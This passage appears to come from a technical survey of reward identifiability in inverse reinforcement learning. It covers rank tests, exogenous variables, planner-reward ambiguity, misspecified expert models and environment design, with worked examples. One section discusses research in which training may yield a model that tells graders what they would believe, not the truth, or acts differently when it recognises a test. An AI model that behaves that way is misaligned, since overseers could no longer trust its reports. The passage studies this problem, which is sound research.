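Cao and colleagues also tightened Fu and colleagues' theorem about rewards that depend only on the state. An environment with only one action can be decomposable, but watching an expert who has no choices reveals nothing. In the tightened version, decomposability is necessary and sufficient in deterministic environments, and in random ones where each state has as many independent actions as possible next states. Cao and colleagues' equations also let an observer test whether a state-only reward is possible. Such a reward requires a single set of values v that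 explains the expert's preferences among all the actions in every state, and for many policies no such set exists.

### Random environments and noisy grids

Rolland and colleagues ran their rank test on 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions. All the pairs reached the required rank of 2 × 18 − 1 = 35.

Another experiment used a grid with 100 squares, in which the agent could move up, down, left or right. With probability α, it moved to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. The reward depended on both the square and the direction, with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left, so a state-only method could not have represented it. Observing one expert with α = 0.4 and another with α = 0.2 was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Keeping α fixed and changing the discount factor also worked.

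So two noise levels can be enough, which is a much smaller intervention than Amin and Singh's redesigned mazes. But these recoveries used the experts' exact policies and the exact dynamics. Randomly generated environments are also a favourable case, because every action affects everything in them, whereas most real environments contain things that no action affects.

### Variables the expert cannot influence

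Rolland and colleagues call a variable *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the expert's actions or the rest of the state. Weather, customer demand and stock prices are common examples. They prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

To see why, suppose the walker gets 5 extra points for every step taken in the rain. The total bonus depends on the weather and not on the choice of path, so the walker behaves the same with or without it, however the paths are laid out and however often it rains. In the equations, each environment has a potential that depends only on the weather and produces exactly this bonus. If the weather differs between environments, so do the potentials, but the bonus is the same, so it is consistent with every expert's behaviour. A variable like the weather,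 with k possible values, leaves at least k numbers undetermined, one of which is the usual constant.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't control the variable. But in an environment where the walker can choose between a rainy valley and a dry one, a walker who loves rain will choose the rainy valley, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier observations.

### Predicting behaviour in one more environment

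An observer may not need the exact reward if every reward that fits the experts also leads to the right behaviour in one particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments *generalise* to a third when this is the case.

Their test compares the matrix $M_{12}$ for two experts with the matrix $M_{123}$ for three. The two environments generalise to the third if and only if

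$$\operatorname{rank} M_{12} = \operatorname{rank} M_{123} - |S|$$

A third expert would add |S| unknowns, its value for each state. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the new equations only determine those values and don't constrain the reward any further. The observer can then already predict what the third expert will do and has no need to watch it. If the rank rises by more, some reward fits the first two experts but leads to a suboptimal policy in the third environment.

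The two moving floors have a rank of 2. Adding a third moving floor that takes the mouse to the cheese half the time raises the rank to 4, and 4 − 2 = 2, so the test passes. The observer still doesn't know whether the mouse likes cheese but can predict that it will choose at random again. If the third environment has a working door instead, the rank is 5, and 5 − 2 = 3. The test fails, as it should, because the observer can't predict how a mouse from the moving floors will use a door.

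Observing an agent's behaviour under two discount factors in one environment is often enough to predict its behaviour under a third. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments in which some action commutes with all the others, meaning that the order in which it and another action are taken doesn't change the result. They also give a three-state example where the actions don't commute and the prediction fails. Moves on an ordinary grid commute except at the edges, and the grid still passed the test.

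### Wind and investment

To test this with an exogenous variable, Rolland and colleagues added wind to the grid. The wind blew in one of four directions, chosen at random at each step, and pushed the agent one square further. Including the wind direction in the state gave 400 states. Each expert acted in an environment with a different distribution of winds.

Adding experts reduced the ambiguity until there were four, and adding more did not reduce it further. The reward was still not identified, as the theorem predicts. But when Rolland and colleagues trained an agent on the reward recovered from four experts, under a distribution of winds that none of the experts had faced, its policy matched the optimal one. They suspect that the number four is related to the number of wind directions.

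Their second example is a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and productivity, each with 20 possible levels, which gives 400 states. Investment builds up capital, while productivity fluctuates on its own and is therefore exogenous. The random shocks to productivity had a standard deviation of 0.02 in one observed environment and 0.04 in the other.

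Identification requires a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552, which leaves 248 numbers undetermined, including the constant. Productivity accounts for only 20 of them. Others come from potentials that depend only on capital. These potentials fit both environments because investment builds capital the same way in each.

Even so, the two environments passed the test for generalising to a third, whose standard deviation of 0.6 was at least 15 times that of either observed environment. This change was large, but of the same kind as the change between the two observed environments. If capital instead wore out at a different rate, the potentials on capital would no longer cancel, and an agent trained on the recovered reward could invest badly.

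Lucas wanted economic models to make this sort of prediction. Data from the observed firms may be enough to predict the effects of a policy that only makes business conditions more volatile, but may not be enough for a tax rule that changes what investment achieves. An economist can use the rank test to find out which case applies.

### Restricting the possible rewards

The reward is easier to identify if the observer knows which features it can depend on. If it is a weighted sum of d known features, the unknowns are the d weights and the experts' state values. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this case too.

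In the investment model, the true reward is the firm's output, plus its capital after depreciation, minus its investment. Output depends on capital and productivity in a known way, and all three reward terms appear in the firm's accounts. With these as features, the required rank was 2 × 400 + 3 = 803, and the matrix reached it. The observer could identify the reward exactly, with no unknown constant, from the same two environments that had left 248 numbers undetermined. This works because no weighted sum of these features is constant or depends on productivity alone, so the observer can rule out such additions to the reward.

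The proof applies only if the list of features includes everything a firm's managers care about. Otherwise, the true reward is not among the candidates.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that even one expert can be enough to identify the reward if no nonzero weighted sum of the features is a potential-shaping term. An observer who knows the dynamics can check this with a similar rank calculation.

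They also tried a restriction that doesn't require choosing a few features in advance. In a grid of 36 cells, only two had a non-zero reward. They fitted a reward for every cell, limiting either the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours solutions where most cells have zero reward, or the sum of their squares, which does not. The first limit gave rewards much closer to the true one. Like Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards, it relies on an assumption about what rewards look like, which happened to be correct in this grid.

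### Experts who have to obey limits

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mainly study experts who maximise reward within safety limits. These limits make it harder to identify the expert's reward. In one of their examples, an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2. Without a limit, it would choose the better action 88% of the time, but it is allowed to do so at most 75% of the time, so it chooses that action exactly 75% of the time.

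An observer who doesn't know about the limit will infer that the better action is worth only 1.1 more than the other. If somebody lifts the limit, this observer will wrongly predict that the expert will behave as before. An observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that the advantage is at least 1.1, since an expert who valued the better action more would behave the same way.

They tested the effect in the grid by letting the expert spend at most 2% of its time in each of two restricted areas. They inferred a reward from its exact behaviour, then removed the limits and trained a new policy. These are the losses in true value (including the bonus for randomness) compared with the best possible policy:

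| Method | Rewards allowed on the 20 edge cells | Rewards allowed on all 36 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the limits into account | practically 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Only the version with rewards on edge cells satisfied the condition on features, and it was the only one that transferred perfectly. But accounting for the limits mattered far more than restricting the cells.

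The type of randomness in the expert's behaviour matters too. Rolland and colleagues say that their results also hold if a different strongly convex function replaces the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a counterexample with a squared penalty, under which the expert never takes the worse of two actions. Lowering that action's reward by any amount would then not change the expert's behaviour. Identification up to potential shaping is therefore guaranteed only when the expert takes every action at least occasionally.

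### Exact transfer to every nearby environment

Rolland and colleagues' agents could transfer to new winds without an identified reward because the new environment differed from the old ones in a limited way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied transfer to *every* environment with similar dynamics, however small the differences. They proved that all the rewards that fit the expert lead to the same optimal behaviour there if and only if the observer has identified the reward up to a constant. This holds with or without safety limits.

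The proof shows that for any dynamics, there are two others arbitrarily close to them that together rule out every wrong reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the result for any "full-dimensional" set of dynamics, meaning one that contains some environment and all sufficiently small variations of it.

This is compatible with the results for wind. The set of all wind distributions is not full-dimensional, because the agent cannot influence the wind in any of them. The small variations in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem include environments where a step to the left makes a north wind slightly more likely. In those environments, a hidden preference for north winds affects the best policy.

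A guarantee for all small changes to the dynamics therefore requires as much information about the reward as a guarantee for all changes. The theorem is about exactly optimal behaviour, so it doesn't measure how much an agent loses by being slightly wrong. For a given potential, the leftover shaping shrinks as the change in the dynamics gets smaller. But a single expert's behaviour doesn't limit how large the potential might be, so even a small change could reverse the agent's choice.

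## What more environments cannot settle (2018 to 2026)

No proof so far covers the weather, because no expert can influence it. The remaining gaps come from assumptions about the expert. The proofs assume that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour, and that the expert knows how its environment works. The two-environment results also require the expert's choices to be random in a known way.

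### A maximiser and a minimiser

A mouse that pushes the door to reach the cheese may like cheese and be good at getting it, or it may hate cheese and be so incompetent that it always picks the action it should like least. These two mice would behave identically in every cage.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, build a general argument on cases like this. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's whole policy π can conclude only that p(R) = π. This doesn't restrict R at all, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and returns π. All of these pairs fit the mouse:

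| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for each step with the cheese | picks the best policy |
| −1 for each step with the cheese | picks the worst policy |
| 0 everywhere | ignores the reward, pushes when there is no cheese and otherwise stays |
| 1 for whatever the mouse does, 0 for anything else | picks the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the mouse does, 0 for anything else | picks the lowest immediate reward |

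Adding environments does not help with the second row. Amin and Singh's knockout tournament would identify the minimiser's least favourite state as its favourite. Cao and colleagues' leftover equation, whose failure would show that no single reward explains both policies, would hold exactly, because a noisy minimiser of −R makes each choice as often as a noisy maximiser of R.

The possible damage is large. Suppose a helper wants to act on the person's behalf but cannot tell R from −R. Whatever the helper does, the loss if R is right and the loss if −R is right add up to the whole gap between the best and worst policies. One of the two losses is therefore at least half the gap. (Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.)

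### Why simplicity does not choose the right pair

An obvious way to choose among the pairs that fit is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

A short piece of code can turn any fitting pair into the policy by applying p to R, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pairs in the last three rows of the table need only the policy and a line or two of code, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Simplicity also can't separate the right pair from its opposite, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

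The argument is complete only if the pair that people would recognise as correct is more complex than the last three rows. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and cite evidence of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants differed on which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

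The result depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations like negation are short. They also consider complexity measures that include running time, but these don't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the last three rows, but not other pairs that divide the complexity differently. It would also keep the minimiser, which divides the complexity the same way as the right pair. So even if the conjecture is false, an observer who relies on simplicity may still infer the opposite of the right reward.

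### What a modest assumption can do

People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. The impossibility result applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The two call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few weak ones, combined with enough data, would let us work out what someone wants.

Their example is a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. One could tell them apart by inspecting her decision procedure to see whether she looks at the cards and calls when her chance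 of winning is above a half, or looks at Bob and calls when it is below a half. But this requires knowing what the symbols in the procedure, or in her brain, stand for.

In practice, as they note, an observer would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. This changes the environment, and it is informative only if Alice plays sensibly when she can see everything. That assumption is much weaker than general rationality, since she can still misjudge odds and fall for bluffs, but it rules out the minimiser. It also means the observer should look for easy environments, where a mistake is unlikely.

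Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, starting with one close to noisily rational and adjusting it to fit. Armstrong and Mindermann considered the approach promising, but it ran into significant practical difficulties.

### A slightly wrong model of the expert

An observer who assumes a roughly rational expert still has to choose a formula relating the expert's behaviour to the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the three most common formulas, which they call behavioural models. In the first, the expert always acts optimally. In the other two, the entropy-regularised and *Boltzmann-rational* models, the expert prefers better actions but doesn't always take them. The Boltzmann-rational expert values each action as if all later choices will be perfect. Both of these noisy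 models leave one number per state undetermined. Optimal behaviour leaves much more undetermined, because it shows which action is best but not by how much.

None of these models describes people well. Most work in IRL assumes a constant discount factor, but behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, steep at first and slower later. People are also sensitive to risk, which the standard models ignore. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate one led to smaller errors. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that being wrong about which options the expert had could be catastrophic.

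Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate derive conditions for exactly how far an expert may depart from each model before the inferences fail. They criticise an earlier study by Hong and colleagues (2023) for measuring errors by the numerical distance between rewards, because two numerically close rewards can still lead to very different behaviour.

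The mouse shows how such an error can spread without any warning. Its real discount factor is 0.9, and the observer has seen its exact behaviour with the working door and with the sticking one. Suppose the observer solves Cao and colleagues' equations with a different discount factor. Counting a step spent waiting in the empty compartment as 0, the inferred rewards are:

| Discount factor assumed | Pushing, no cheese | Staying with the cheese | Pushing, with the cheese |
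|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.42 | 1.04 |

All three rows reproduce both of the mouse's policies perfectly and satisfy the leftover equation. The observer who assumed 0.5 would conclude from the two environments that the mouse enjoys pushing doors when it has no cheese.

In a third cage, pushing does nothing and waiting in the empty compartment brings the cheese 20% of the time. An agent trained on the last row, with the assumed discount factor of 0.5, pushes forever because it values pushing at 0.76 and waiting at 0.47. An agent trained on the middle row, with a factor of 0.8, waits and gets the cheese. It would make the same mistake only if waiting worked less than about 7% of the time. In this example a smaller modelling error does less harm, but how much less depends on the new environment.

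Changing the discount factor can also cause trouble even when the original inference was sound. Potential shaping is harmless only for the discount factor it was made for. Under a new factor γ′, each step leaves an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′). The walker's shaped reward written on (s, a, s′), with a potential of 2 on village x, still worked after the paths were rerouted. But for an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 at the *original* fork, this reward makes turning left worth 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 and turning right worth 1, so the agent turns left, away from the river.

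### Agents that act on their own beliefs

A mouse that never pushes the door may dislike cheese or believe the door leads nowhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much beliefs matter when the observer already knows what the agent wants. They assume the agent acts on an internal causal model of the world, and that this model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. Even then, the agent's behaviour in other environments may be unpredictable.

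In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and wants patients to recover. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. Then the AI has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will it choose?

The training data determine the cure rates for the 40% of patients who would have had that blood pressure anyway. They don't show what either treatment does at the new level for the other 60%, so the AI could believe anything about those patients. Overall, it could believe that treatment 1 cures between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment 0 between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that match the training data exactly. Treatment 1 cures 80% and treatment 0 cures 20% under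 the first model, while the figures are 40% and 80% under the second.

Their general test compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. When the agent has no further information about the individual case, it can rule out decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

$$P_d(Y{=}1, z) - \left(P_{d^*}(Y{=}1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\right) > 0$$

where Y = 1 is a good outcome and z is the value that the change imposes. Here the left side is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 for treatment 1 against treatment 0, and −0.8 the other way round, so neither treatment can be excluded. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the observer could have been sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Prediction is therefore easier when the new condition was already common in training.

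Weaker assumptions about the agent make the bounds worse:

| What the observer knows about the AI | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0, at least | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs match the training data | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy for recovery that is met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
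| It pursues a proxy with no known link to recovery | −1 | −1 |

Training in several environments tightens the bounds, because the observer can take the highest lower bound for one treatment from one environment and the lowest upper bound for the other treatment from another. But this requires knowing what the new environment changes. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that the causes of some variable will be different, but not how, then its past behaviour cannot rule out any decision. For example, the agent might believe that the change reverses the effect of everything it does.

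Could an observer find out the agent's beliefs first? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show that this is possible for an agent that accepts goals as instructions. The observer gives it a choice between two ways of succeeding, each a sequence of steps, and its choice shows which one is more likely to work. Repeating this with different pairs recovers the probability of each transition. If the agent can handle goals with n steps and its success rate is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in a transition probability P is at most

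$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For 50-step goals, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, this comes to about 0.11. The procedure recovers the real environment if the agent is competent there, but recovers the agent's model of the environment if the agent is competent only when judged by that model. It recovers nothing from agents that look just one step ahead.

Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which any two determine the third, given enough variety. IRL infers the goal from the environment and the policy, while their method infers the environment from the goal and the policy. An observer who doubts that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given, and doesn't know what the agent believes, has only the policy to work from.

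### When the grader is wrong in the environments that matter

For an agent in training, the corresponding difficulty is *goal-environment ambiguity*. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a set of training environments ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every one. They prove that if training may produce any agent that is optimal in those environments, it may produce one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. This follows from the definition, since an agent with the wrong objective is also optimal in training. The lemma also covers an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test, if all the training environments look like tests.

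In the cases so far, the remedy would be to add an environment that distinguishes the possible objectives, but in Friedl and colleagues' main case this backfires. They study how to train an AI to report honestly what it believes, including things its developers can't check, a problem Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. Suppose a model learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and its answers are graded by an engineer who is always right during training. The model may learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would think. Its answers would differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

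Those are the distinguishing environments, and the engineer's feedback is wrong in exactly those cases. If the developers leave them out, training may produce a model that simulates the engineer. If they include them, and the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable model will be such a simulator. This is because a model can get the maximum score only by agreeing with the engineer. To avoid this result, developers who add these environments must also improve the grader.

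The result about a grader who is always right in training is the easier of these results to dispute. It describes what training *may* produce when nothing in it favours one capable agent over another, and real training methods probably do favour some. Nobody knows whether they favour the honest one. The theorem covers methods that select only on behaviour, so a method that also examines the model's internals could avoid its conclusion, but Friedl and colleagues do not offer one.

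### Choosing a reward when many remain

Unlike Cao and colleagues' noisy expert, an expert who never errs shows only that each chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives. Many rewards fit that evidence unless the experimenter can keep designing new environments. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli describe a recent approach in *Offline Inverse RL* that estimates the *feasible set*, which contains all the rewards that fit. This postpones the choice of a reward, but anyone who wants to use the result must eventually choose one.

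Most methods simply return some member of the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever does least badly in the worst case:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ L(r, x)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set, x is the choice, such as a policy or a prediction, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The value of this expression also measures how much loss the missing information could cause, so one can use it to decide whether to collect more information before acting.

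They demonstrate this on a small road with three lanes, where Alice values driving past a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The task is to predict how much more she likes always steering right than always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that fit imply answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The cautious prediction is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A prediction from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback does not settle which way Alice prefers to steer.

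When choosing a reward, the cautious choice may lie outside the feasible set, just as the centre of a ring is never far from any part of the ring but is not on it. The framework also allows for an expert who falls short of the optimum by up to t. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann asked for. It tolerates ordinary mistakes but rules out an expert who minimises the reward, if the resulting loss would exceed t. However, solving the problem is often hard, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles only comparisons between two given policies.

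Averaging is less pessimistic. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible set. Because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, this is also the best policy for the average reward, or *centroid*. The average depends on how the rewards are weighted. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has observed anything, even though it seems neutral. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and advantages that a reward can produce, which treats all policies alike.

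With this weighting, the centroid for an optimal expert is 1 for the action the expert took and 0 for any other, in every state the expert visited. This is the reward described earlier that merely restates the policy. For an entropy-regularised expert, the centroid is log π(a|s), which is what Cao and colleagues' formula gives when every state has the same value. In both cases, an observer who treats all the possible rewards evenly ends up telling the agent to repeat what the expert did.

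Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same thing. They reversed the controls in a 10 × 10 grid, so that "left" moved the agent right, and planned with the centroid. The resulting policy closely resembled one designed to copy the expert's actions as often as possible. They did not score the policy against a true reward, so the experiment shows how the method behaves but not whether that behaviour is desirable.

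An agent trained on the centroid can fail when the mouse's controls are reversed, so that pushing keeps the mouse where it is and staying put moves it to the other compartment. Starting in the empty compartment, this agent pushes forever, collecting 1 point a step, and never reaches the cheese. At a discount factor of 0.9, it loses all 9 available points if the mouse likes cheese, but gets the full 10 if the mouse likes repeating those actions. A cautious agent that considers only these two rewards can limit its loss to about 4.7 in either case by pushing once and then choosing to stay put at every later step, which moves it back and forth between the compartments.

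## From perfect knowledge to a few demonstrations (2024 to 2026)

A cautious agent can hedge between the possible rewards only if someone has identified them. Rolland and colleagues' rank test does this using the expert's exact choice probabilities. A real observer can only estimate those probabilities from a limited number of demonstrations, so some wrong rewards fit almost as well as the true one. From 2024 on, researchers studied how much harm these wrong rewards can do in a new environment, and how to choose environments that rule them out with few demonstrations.

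### A reward that passes the rank test and fails

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, gives an example that differs in one detail from the mouse on its two moving floors. As before, the mouse can stay put or push, gets 1 for each step with the cheese and has a discount factor of 0.9. In the first cage, the floor carries it to the empty compartment 75% of the time, whatever it does. In the second cage, this happens 25% of the time, except that if the mouse stays put in the empty compartment, its chance of remaining there is 25% plus a small amount β.

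Suppose the observer infers the exact negative of the true reward, −1 for each step with the cheese. With β = 0.01 and a weight of 1 on the bonus for randomness, the two rewards predict the following behaviour in the empty compartment:

| Cage | Mouse that likes cheese | Mouse that dislikes cheese |
|---|---|---|
| First floor | pushes 50% of the time | pushes 50% of the time |
| Second floor | pushes 50.2% of the time | pushes 49.8% of the time |
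| Third cage, with a one-way door to the cheese | pushes 79% of the time | pushes 4% of the time |

On the first floor, the mouse's actions have no effect, so both rewards fit perfectly. On the second floor, its actions have almost no effect. An observer would have to watch about 200,000 choices in the empty compartment to separate the two predictions by four standard errors. Under the learned reward, the mouse's behaviour on the second floor would be only about 0.0001 short of optimal.

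Yet this pair of floors passes the rank test for any β above zero. The proof uses the determinant βγ(1 − γ), which here is 0.0009. The rank test only checks whether the determinant is zero, but with finite data, how close it is to zero also matters.

In the third cage, pushing leads from the empty compartment to the cheese for good, and staying put keeps the mouse where it is. A new agent trained on the learned reward hardly ever pushes. If it starts in the empty compartment, it loses 9.63 in true value, including the bonus for randomness. If it starts with the cheese, it loses nothing, so the average loss is 4.81. (The paper's formula for the third environment seems to contain a misprint. As printed, it leads to a loss of 1.14, while the cage described here reproduces the paper's figure of 4.81.)

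Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a learned reward *ε-transferable* to a set of environments if an agent trained on that reward loses at most ε of true value in each one. Earlier theorems were about ε = 0, which nobody can expect to reach with a finite number of demonstrations.

### Angles between environments

A better test has to measure how different two environments are. In each environment, the rewards that fit the expert's behavior are the true reward plus any potential shaping for those dynamics. These rewards form a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, that passes through the true reward. A second environment gives a second surface, and with perfect data only the rewards on both surfaces remain possible. With imperfect data, each surface thickens into a slab. The overlap between two slabs is small when they cross at a right angle and extends farther as they become closer to parallel.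 The negative reward lies in the overlap of two nearly parallel slabs, far from the true reward.

*Principal angles* extend the angle between two lines to surfaces with more dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one surface and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between directions perpendicular to those already used. A singular value decomposition gives all of them. For two environments, the first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is a form of shaping in both. The second angle is above zero exactly when the pair passes the rank test.

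The second angle is about 0.4 degrees for the two floors with β = 0.01, and about 17 degrees for the earlier cages, where one door works and the other opens one time in ten. If β is zero, the angle is also zero, even though one floor takes the mouse to the cheese three times as often as the other. A large change in the transition probabilities can therefore give the observer no useful information.

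The first theorem is about learning from two experts. Suppose that, judged by the learned reward, each expert falls short of the best policy by at most $\hat\varepsilon$. Then in *any* environment with the same states and actions, an agent trained on the learned reward loses at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle and η and σ are constants that depend on the size of the problem and the randomness of the experts. With the same constants and the same $\hat\varepsilon$, this limit is about 2,000 times higher for the two floors than for the two doors.

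The second theorem is about one expert and a nearby target. It limits the loss to

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left(\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}\right)$$

Here $\theta_{\max}$ is the *largest* principal angle between the expert's environment and the target, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the observer considers possible. D limits the hidden potentials, which a single expert's behaviour cannot do. A reward can therefore transfer either because the training environments differed enough to expose wrong rewards, or because the new environment is too similar to the old one for a wrong reward to matter.

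These guarantees are too weak to use as they stand. For a cage with two compartments, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, two of the factors in 1/(ησ) multiply to about two trillion. The limit also gets worse as the expert becomes less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that the theorems cover the worst case.

Their experiment tested whether the angle matters in practice. In a 6 × 6 grid, wind pushed the agent one extra square with a set probability. One expert had a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The wind strength ranged from 0.01 to 1, and each expert supplied between a thousand and a million demonstrations of 100 steps. As the wind got stronger, the second angle grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one, and agents trained on the learned reward did better in two new environments.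 One had a south wind, and the other had no wind but rotated the four controls. The improvement was greater with the rotated controls. When the angle was small, the learned reward depended heavily on the random numbers the fitting started from.

Even in this small grid, the method needed many demonstrations, and its guarantee requires four times as many to halve $\hat\varepsilon$. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) improved on this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With n demonstrations from one fixed environment, the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. They measure the error only in directions that affect the expert's behaviour, so the faster rate doesn't help with shaping, for which the observer still needs a second environment.

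### Choosing the environment where the best guess does worst

An observer who can ask for demonstrations in different environments should avoid pairs like the two floors. Amin and Singh had a greedy rule for choosing environments, but their experimenter saw the agent's whole policy each time. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) proposed a rule for learners that see only a few trajectories.

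Their learner keeps a probability for each possible reward. For every available environment, it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss given these probabilities. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that smallest loss is greatest:

$$\max_{T}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the value that policy π loses in environment T if R is the true reward. In slides for a 2024 conference, Kleine Buening and colleagues work through an example with two candidate rewards, which have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In one maze, the same route is best under both rewards, so the expected loss is zero and a demonstration there would be useless. In the other maze, the best route under the likelier reward has a value of zero under the less likely one, where the best possible value is $0.9^{12}$. The expected loss is $0.3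 \times 0.9^{12}$, or about 0.085 (the slides give 0.06), so the learner picks this maze.

The rule ignores uncertainty that has no practical consequences. If two candidates disagree only about a square that no good route crosses, the disagreement causes no loss, so the learner uses no demonstrations to resolve it. If the largest expected loss reaches zero, the average of the remaining rewards leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment.

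Kleine Buening and colleagues tried it in a maze with three goal squares and some lava, where the learner could add or move walls. An expert in a fixed maze always goes to the nearest goal, so unlimited demonstrations there would never reveal the other two. Their learner chose three mazes and received two expert trajectories in each. From these it located all three goals and most of the lava, whereas learning from one fixed maze or from randomly drawn ones missed some of the goals.

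For larger problems they combined the rule with Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL. The combined method fits a single state-only reward to all the environments and a separate shaping term to each. Since adversarial IRL produces no probabilities, they treated the rewards learned from the individual environments as equally likely candidates. Each method got 50 demonstrations. The ones that used several environments drew them from a list of 20, and the tests took place in 10 others. These are the average scores in the test environments, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

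| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Adversarial IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Adversarial IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

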